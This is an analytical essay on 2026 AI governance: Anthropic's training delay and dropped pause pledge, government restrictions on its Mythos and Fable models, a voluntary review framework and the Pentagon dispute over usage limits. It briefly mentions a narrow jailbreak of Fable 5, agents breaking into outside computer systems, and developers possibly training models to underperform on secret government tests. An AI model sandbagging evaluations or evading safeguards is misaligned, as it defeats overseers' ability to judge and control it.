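Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may substantially affect Anthropic's position, but its effect on AI progress could be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues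 during the delay, so most of the six weeks is not lost. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect.

The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

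These estimates depend on one group's model of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. They also measure only how much time the world gains. Anthropic mainly wanted its next model to be harder to steal and better aligned, and six weeks of work might achieve that even if the pause barely delays dangerous capabilities.

### Slowing down without a pledge

The November delay gives some support to Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge. Anthropic held back a model though no rule required it to, and for reasons the old thresholds might not have covered. A company that can act on its own judgment can delay a model without waiting for a test result that may be ambiguous.

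But the delay also weakens the argument Anthropic made in February. If a lab can slow down alone for six weeks and consider it worthwhile, the collective action problem rules out only long or open-ended unilateral promises. Anthropic could have kept a smaller pledge, such as delaying a model by up to two months if its safeguards were not ready, and longer only if its rivals did the same, but Appendix A contains no such minimum.

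Anthropic could reply that the AI Futures estimate proves its point, because a delay short enough for one lab to accept gains the world very little time. This is a good argument for common rules but not against a limited pledge, because the benefit Anthropic expected from the delay was a safer model.

A pledge would also have made the delay easier to check. Amodei wrote that Anthropic now required "a higher standard of alignment and security", but the passage announcing the delay gives no way to tell when the company had met it. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The old RSP would at least have given outsiders a published threshold to compare with the company's conduct, although Anthropic's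 experience with biological tests suggests the comparison would often have been inconclusive.

Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is also a kind of pause pledge, but its threshold is much higher than the old one's, and there is no agreed test for whether it has been met.

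The old pledge would have mattered most when waiting would hurt the company and Anthropic's leaders were tempted to go ahead. In November they wanted to wait, and investors did not punish them for it. If a rival releases a clearly better model before January and Anthropic's safeguards are still not ready, whether Anthropic waits will be much better evidence of whether it needed the pledge.

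## When the government restricts a model instead of demanding it

Anthropic had already held back a model in 2026 before the November delay. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plan to release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By early June it had extended access from about 50 organizations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge six weeks before the announcement, so that pledge did not force the decision.

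The danger was real, though perhaps smaller than the first reports implied. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser within two weeks. But when Anthropic tested the model's attacks on a simplified version of Firefox, almost every success relied on the same two bugs. On the day of the announcement, a few members of a private online group reportedly got around the restriction and into Mythos, using details from a data breach at another company.

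### Government users despite the label

Within hours of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in bank executives to warn them about the model. Several banks began testing it at the two officials' urging. The Treasury had announced after February 27 that it was ending all use of Claude, but by mid-April it was seeking access to Mythos. White House officials met Anthropic on April 16.

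On April 19, less than two weeks after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply chain risk label, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos. Pentagon components, including the NSA, had until September to remove Anthropic's products, so the agency may not have broken any order. Still, an agency that believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would probably not start using a new and more powerful model from the company.

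### The executive order of June 2

Mythos also prompted the administration to set up a way of seeing such models early. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
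2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the lab releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. If a lab planned to give a model to power companies on October 1 and to everyone on November 1, the government could start using it on September 1.

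Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that under a voluntary process, major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It also noted a shift from the Biden administration's concern with AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to security against cyberattacks.

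The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. In a memorandum three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Early access could therefore serve as a safety test, a head start for the government's own hackers, or both. The order allows restrictions on how the government uses a model during the review, but the administration has kept the resulting framework secret.

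### The export-control order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards and was available only to approved organizations. When Fable's filters flag a request about subjects such as hacking or biology, a weaker model answers it instead.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that day to make sure it complied.

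The order relied on the export rules about releasing technology to foreign nationals. Those rules also let the Commerce Department restrict a single company by letter, without first publishing a regulation, as it did with Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the directive cited concerns over "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic would therefore have found this order harder to challenge than the supply chain risk label, although it could still have raised constitutional claims.

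The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

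Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company had warned at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

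The stated reason fits the order poorly. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner could, and a weakness in Fable's safeguards was no reason to suspend Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately supplied without some of those safeguards. The order also covered the British institute's foreign staff, who had helped look for jailbreaks. Still, officials did not have to accept Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and foreign intelligence services would certainly want a strong hacking model.

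The government may have been punishing Anthropic again. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and were continuing the dispute over military use. This is less convincing as a full explanation because the administration also made a request of OpenAI two weeks later, though OpenAI's request came before its launch and Anthropic received an order after its own.

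The government eased the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Anthropic began restoring Mythos to some American organizations, more than 100 according to *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions on both models, and they returned the next day. Better safeguards might explain why the department let Fable 5 return, but not why Mythos returned first. The government seems to have cared at least as much about who the users were as about the jailbreak.

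Anthropic faced considerable commercial risk. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and Fortune (2026) noted that investors might doubt whether it could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling out its models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

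### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Mythos began to return, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, went further and described the partners as vetted by the government.

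OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

| Model | Who decided to limit access | Who could use it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organizations, later about 200 | Anthropic released Fable 5, with more safeguards, after two months |
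| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, by order | Nobody outside Anthropic at first, then some US organizations for Mythos | Both returned on July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of partners | The government cleared a broad launch by July 8 |

Anthropic could have ended the first restriction whenever it judged the risk acceptable, but the companies needed the government's agreement to end the other two, or at least acted as if they did. All three looked much alike to customers without access.

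### Voluntary testing or a license?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he writes that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it. None of these steps amounts to licensing alone, but he thinks they do together, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) added that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

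Conner worries about favoritism. Hypothetically, a president could secretly give his own party, but not the other, access to a new model before an election, or delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Some on the right share his diagnosis. On the day GPT-5.6 launched, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime.

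The administration describes the same process as voluntary cooperation that avoids "overly burdensome regulation". The text of the order supports that description, and Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have used the order to impose licensing, because he cited no statute that would allow it. Export-control law provides some of that missing authority. A developer can legally decline an early review, but the Commerce Department can then restrict its model by letter. If companies believe that declining will lead to a restriction, the government does not need to make the review compulsory.

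The current system lacks the criteria, deadlines for officials and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide, and these gaps matter more than the system's label. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, and that the June 12 order did not meet that standard. Conner wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order created useful foundations for regulation but should have made them mandatory. All three accept some government control over releases.

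The administration finished the framework in early August, after a White House meeting with the main AI companies, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from companies with less access to officials. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released a letter in which a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

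The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and they may reveal what the NSA can do. These reasons don't justify hiding which models need a review or how long a review takes. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models.

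### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. By then, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems in a series of incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing". The accord mentions possible future laws but doesn't specify any. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

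The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, give the deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
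| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls, including ones to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

All of this remains voluntary. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies say only that they will "aim" to hold the board meeting. An auditor could also do little about a company that set itself weak standards and met them.

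The Accord probably has the greatest effect on the companies that were doing the least about safety. Anthropic already had outside evaluators by the end of November, so hiring an auditor adds little to its existing plans. xAI had repeatedly revised its safety framework without publishing an explanation, so having to show its controls to an outsider could make a real difference.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of his vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic and now helps oversee the company's safety promises.

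### Safety commitments and the state's own aims

Some of this control does what safety-first labs said they wanted. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and the June order set up a similar arrangement for other developers' models. Government testers may catch dangers that a company has missed or has a commercial reason to play down. A rule that applies to every American lab also eases the collective action problem. For a few days at the end of June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could freely sell its newest model. Chinese developers faced no such restriction, and RANE warned that limits on American models could help them win foreign customers.

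But the government's aims cover only part of what the labs promised. The June order sets its threshold by hacking ability alone, while Anthropic's safety framework also covers biological weapons and models that speed up AI research, so a model could be dangerous in ways that never trigger a government review. The export order distinguished users by nationality, which matters for espionage but is a weak predictor of whether a particular person will misuse a model.

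Control over releases also gives officials something to bargain with. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration standing between a lab and its revenue "can extract concessions". For example, officials could delay a model until its developer dropped limits like those Anthropic defended in February and accepted "all lawful uses". A company would find that harder to resist than the loss of a $200 million contract, because the delay would affect all its customers. Officials are not known to have done this.

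The June order may also have discouraged labs from being candid. Anthropic had publicly described Mythos as dangerous and predicted that someone would eventually defeat Fable's safeguards. It then lost both models for almost three weeks over a much smaller flaw. A developer that expects such treatment has a reason to be more guarded about its next model, which would leave outsiders with less information about the risks.

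National security pressure can tighten limits on AI models as well as loosen them. In February the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for restricting Claude too much, and less than four months later the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict two models further. The demands are compatible if the government wants few limits on its own use of AI and more control over everyone else's. The Accord, which is the measure companies could most easily ignore, fits that pattern less well because it asks them to monitor their own models more closely without giving the government any new use of them.

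## Should a company be able to limit what a government does with its AI?

The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for either use Anthropic ruled out, so their dispute was mainly about who should decide. The government's defenders think a company that limits how an army uses its product is taking over a decision that belongs to elected officials. Anthropic's defenders think it was only choosing what to sell.

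### The government's arguments

While the Pentagon was still reviewing its relationship with Anthropic, its CTO, Emil Michael, argued that it was undemocratic for the company to limit military use of its AI. Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the detailed rules. The Pentagon would therefore not let a supplier add its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed", he said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Unlike a president who lets the military misuse AI, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cannot be voted out.

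Michael made Congress sound more involved than it has been. The Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the directive on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy, not a statute. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Hendrix (2026) that Congress had recently required the Pentagon to report when it waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons. He called this requirement "the bare minimum". Anthropic's limits therefore mostly restricted what the executive branch could decide alone, and did not override a choice Congress had made.

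David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, makes a better version of the democratic argument in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026). He agrees with both red lines but thinks Anthropic should not be the one to draw them. A new chief executive or board could quietly drop them. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted them, voters would not have learned what the administration wanted to do with AI, and Congress would have felt less pressure to act. He notes that Congress passed its main law on intelligence surveillance in 1978 only after a Senate committee had exposed spying on Americans.

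For months before the dispute became public, Anthropic's limits applied to the Pentagon and prompted no law, which gives Gantt's argument a little support. But Congress had also failed to regulate the government's data purchases when no AI company was restricting them, so private limits are probably not the main obstacle to a law. Anthropic's refusal also produced the publicity Gantt wants. Amodei argued in a television interview that Congress should set formal rules (The Singju Post, 2026), and more than two dozen former officials, academics and policy experts asked Congress for clear policies on AI surveillance (Gizmodo, *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*). A public limit can protect people until Congress acts, and it is less likely than a secret one to have the effect Gantt fears.

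Michael's other main argument was that he needed a reliable partner, one who would not "wig out in the middle" (Gairola, 2026, *Pentagon Tech Chief Emil Michael Slams Anthropic*). The Republic reported that he had in mind the planned Golden Dome missile defense system and swarms of armed drones. If drones attack a base faster than people can react, the defenders may have to let a machine shoot. The D.C. Circuit majority shared the concern, noting that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

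A supplier can fail an army in several ways, which don't all need the same remedy. A model may refuse a request because of its training, but every lab trains its models to refuse some things, and the Pentagon can test for this before deployment. A contractual limit cannot stop Claude mid-operation, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts or shut the model down, though the limit might make a careful officer hesitate. Anthropic might also withhold its next version, which would leave the Pentagon with an aging model and some time to replace it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper by Wei and Shu (2026), recommends that armies treat models as replaceable parts and keep the rules, records and final approval in their own systems. That would reduce the risk without requiring every supplier to give up its limits.

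Vague limits are harder to fix. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive". People may disagree about whether an aircraft carrier near a hostile coast is defending itself or threatening an attack. According to Pirate Wires, Michael said he could not foresee every exception for a department of three million people.

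The law is vague too, since the Pentagon's directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers interpret vague terms, while a contract with limits gives the company a say. Michael's argument is much stronger against the limit on weapons than against the limit on surveillance, because there is no time to consult a supplier during a missile attack, but a surveillance program can run for years, which leaves plenty of time for an outsider to object.

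Supporters of the government also say that other arms suppliers do not choose targets. One Republican voter in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) compared Anthropic to a fork maker forbidding customers to use forks with their right hand. Anthropic wanted to exclude two kinds of use, not to choose targets, and Gantt accepts that such restrictions are legal and common. A missile also has a fairly fixed purpose when the Pentagon orders it, whereas the same copy of Claude can summarize a report today and sort through phone records tomorrow. The buyer and seller can define a general model's purpose only in the contract or through its training.

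Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that if AI is that powerful, no government will tolerate a private company deciding how the government may use it. His prediction is plausible, but the government could still be wrong, because more powerful AI is also more dangerous for officials to use without outside limits. Thompson himself wants new laws and better oversight of surveillance.

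### The company's arguments

Anthropic's simplest argument is that any seller may turn down a customer's terms. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute* describes the conflict as a procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. Amodei acknowledged the buyer's right too, writing that choosing contractors was the Pentagon's "prerogative".

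Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, gave the best reply after Anthropic won in federal court in San Francisco. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His colleague Leigh Ann O'Neill had made the same point in April about companies that market themselves as indispensable, in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026).

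This objection had some force in late 2025 when, as a speaker at the Hoover Institution noted, Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems. A customer with only one supplier cannot easily refuse its terms. But the Pentagon had accepted those terms in writing, and Anthropic offered to help it move to another supplier. Any veto could last only until the Pentagon replaced Claude, which took about seven months. Thayer gives the Pentagon a good reason to avoid depending on one company and, if it does depend on one, to settle the terms first.

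Anthropic's second argument, that the law has fallen behind AI, is most convincing for surveillance. As Toh pointed out, the military already holds a lot of Americans' data, which it buys from brokers or picks up while watching foreigners. In the past, people had some protection because studying it all took so much work. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to piece together one person's life from these records. Doing this for a million people would take one analyst about 500 years of full-time work. If a model needs a minute per person, a thousand copies could finish in 17 hours. These figures are illustrative, but AI could make legal surveillance much easier without any change in the law.

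Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to DW. His definition of mass surveillance probably excluded the analysis of purchased records, which the government considers lawful. The contract would have settled whether that definition applied.

A gap in the law is also a reason to change the law, and a contract that nobody can enforce is a poor substitute. Kat Duffy, speaking alongside Toh, said she did not understand how Anthropic would detect mass surveillance. It might, for example, discover that most commercial data brokers used its software. She hoped AI companies would support much stronger privacy laws, although these would also restrict the data the companies use to build their products.

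The third argument is that a model's maker knows where the model fails. Nearly 50 employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic on this in a court brief, writing that the best systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*). The employees' view carries some weight because they work for Anthropic's competitors, though people who sign such briefs are likely to care about the issue already.

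The Pentagon could reply that a maker's knowledge of its product gives it a duty to warn but no right to forbid. An aircraft manufacturer publishes a maximum safe speed, and an air force may decide that exceeding it is worth the risk. The military also tests each model itself and knows more about combat than Anthropic does. AI companies have sometimes made bolder claims about their products, and some experts blame the industry's marketing for persuading the government to use AI for high-stakes work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026).

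But a warning protects only the buyer. Civilians near a target have not agreed to the risk, and Amodei gave their safety as one of his reasons for refusing. The risk to them justifies declining to supply an unreliable weapon, at least until someone shows that it works.

### Four claims that people often merge

People who say they support Anthropic or the government may mean different things. They may be talking about Anthropic's right to refuse a contract, its right to keep limits in one, whether its two limits are wise, or the government's right to punish a refusal.

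| | May a company refuse a contract? | May it keep limits inside one? | Were these two limits wise? | May the government punish a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gantt | Yes | Legally yes, but Congress should set them | Yes | No |
| Thayer | Yes | Not once the military depends on the product | Gives no view | Defends the label as a response to risk |

Almost everyone accepts that a company may refuse a government contract. The main exception was Hegseth, who threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to sell.

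The right to keep limits in a contract is weaker, because it depends on the buyer's agreement. The Pentagon agreed to such limits in July 2025, so Anthropic could hold it to them, but Anthropic could not insist on the same terms in the next contract.

Someone could defend both rights and still think Anthropic chose the wrong limits. Its weapons restriction allowed Claude to propose thousands of targets, provided a human approved them. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's would prevent mass surveillance of foreigners, which worries American allies. Others might think the limits too strict because, for example, they could slow missile defense.

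Many of Anthropic's most prominent supporters defended only its right not to be punished, without endorsing a supplier's limits on weapons. Newsday (2026) reported that 22 former senior military officials backed the company in court, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix, the officials' brief objected to civilian leaders using national security powers as "retribution" and warned that this would damage the military's partnerships with technology companies. A group of former judges wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to KVIA. Rosen similarly notes that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids.

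### What the public thinks

Two polls found more support for Anthropic's side than for the government's. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) uses a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults from February 25, 2026, the day before Amodei refused. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March, after the Pentagon applied the label.

| Question | Company's side | Government's side |
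|---|---|---|
| May AI companies restrict uses, or must they give the military full access? (Morning Consult) | 53% | 29% |
| Should the government use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? (Morning Consult) | 45% no | 35% yes |
| Who decides if a company objects to a military use? (Change Research) | 42% the company | 17% the military; 23% wanted a compromise |
| Anthropic or Hegseth? (Change Research) | 47% | 31% |

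The wording of the questions probably helped Anthropic. Change Research told voters that the company's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth wanted support "without conditions", though he had asked for lawful uses. The questions about company rights left out the Pentagon's simplest option, buying from another supplier. In the February poll, 56% of respondents had heard not much or nothing about the dispute.

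Party loyalty strongly affected answers when the question named Hegseth. Republicans preferred him to Anthropic by 62% to 14% in Change Research's own figures, although Change Research says support for Anthropic "holds across party lines". In February, 43% of Republicans had said that companies should be allowed to restrict their technology. The questions differed, so the gap does not prove that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests many Republicans like the principle more than they like Anthropic.

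Support for limits is also much broader than trust in the companies that set them. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, only 14% of respondents chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board. These results fit Gantt's view better than Amodei's.

On weapons, 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, with almost no difference between the parties. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% favored "meaningful human judgment" in a March poll for an advocacy group. The public is stricter than Anthropic here, since Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may one day be essential. Opinion could change if an enemy used such weapons first. Gallup has found that Americans' support for AI weapons depends on whether other countries develop them.

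### If a rival will supply it anyway

A common objection to refusing is that it achieves nothing, because a rival will sell the government the same thing. This is true if the rival's model is a close substitute, the government can switch without delay, and the refusal does not affect what anyone else does. None of these conditions was fully met when Claude was replaced.

The Pentagon had no close substitute for Claude ready on its classified networks in February. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By October the substitutes seem to have been good enough. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026). But Sankar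 works for a military contractor, and Michael, who also praised the new models, had led the fight against Anthropic, so neither had much reason to admit to problems.

The Pentagon took about seven months to switch from Claude, but Anthropic's refusal probably delayed any use of AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by a few months at most. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the switch, almost entirely for work Anthropic was happy to support. If it had wanted a model for the uses Anthropic refused, it would have needed only one willing supplier, and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by April at the latest.

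The refusal did affect other people. On the day Amodei announced it, more than 100 Google employees asked their chief scientist for similar limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to look careful. Criticism of OpenAI that weekend led it to add a restriction on purchased data to its contract. Without Anthropic's example, critics would have had little to compare OpenAI's terms with.

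TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that Anthropic's punishment would make technology companies reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Other companies may have concluded that they should sell without conditions, and Google accepted terms allowing "any lawful government purpose" two months later. Anthropic's refusal therefore probably did little to keep a capable model from the Pentagon, but it helped improve one rival's terms on surveillance.

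A refusal could be right even if it changed nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that George's convictions should count for something, and that an ethics based only on outcomes leaves them out. The excuse that someone else would do it could also justify almost any wrong that enough people are willing to commit. But a company that refuses for George's reason should not claim to have made the world safer.

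### Influence from within

George might instead take the job and work slowly. AI labs make a more respectable version of this argument when they say that by working with the military, a careful supplier can influence how it uses AI. This works if the supplier can see what the military is doing, the military takes its advice, and the supplier can leave if the advice fails.

Anthropic had little of this influence. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, an executive's question about an operation counted against it, and the government punished it for keeping to its terms. This is why Duffy doubts that OpenAI's right to walk away is worth much.

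Still, the Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two limits for almost a year, and Anthropic would have had no limits to defend if it had stayed out. OpenAI has better access than Anthropic had, since its cleared engineers work alongside military staff and it says it controls its own filters. It also got its extra wording on surveillance within days, when the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude. A supplier probably has the most influence before the customer has signed with others. By December 2026 the Pentagon had several suppliers, so each could expect less influence.

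### Should a safety-first lab have taken military work at all?

Some critics think Anthropic gave up the important principle long before February. The Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a court brief supporting neither side. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) says that the red line on fully autonomous weapons does not address the danger from partly autonomous ones. The groups argue that Claude gives people too little time to check whether a target is lawful. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that the groups accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes" in Iran.

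The accusation goes beyond the public evidence, because fast targeting is not in itself a war crime and Claude's role in the strikes is unknown. But the groups are right that Anthropic's limits did not cover such targeting. The company cannot reassure them because it chose to supply a system whose use it cannot observe.

Amodei answers that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and that partly autonomous weapons are already vital in Ukraine. Someone who accepts this can support military work in general and still ask for better checks on targeting. Anthropic might add that careless labs would replace any careful ones that stayed away. But the Pentagon could use the same argument against the two red lines. To be consistent, Anthropic would need to show that its involvement makes the permitted uses safer, and that no amount of care would make the excluded ones acceptable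 yet.

A writer in Small Wars Journal calls Anthropic's virtue "selective", because the company refuses some military uses while building products that Amodei expects to eliminate many office jobs. This may be a fair criticism of its reputation, but the company could be right about surveillance even if it is wrong about jobs.

Thayer and the human rights groups want opposite things, but a cautious lab could draw similar advice from their arguments. If a supplier loses the right to set terms once the military depends on it, a lab with firm limits should avoid work it would do only if those limits held. Anthropic could have offered Claude for logistics and network defense, on systems where it could monitor use, and left classified operations to others. It would have earned less and had less influence over how the military used AI, but the Pentagon would have had no veto to object to.

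## What can make a commitment hold

A lab that avoids risky contracts still has to keep its other promises when keeping them would hurt it. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining between nuclear powers, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to concede. For example, if an army burns the bridge behind it, its enemy can no longer hope to frighten it into retreating.

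Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why promises tend to fail when nothing binds the people who make them. In one of their examples, a government says it will never build dams to protect houses on a flood plain. People ignore the announcement and build there because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the better policy. Anthropic's pause pledge had a similar problem, because the company gave up little by making it in 2023 and would have had to give up the most when it applied.

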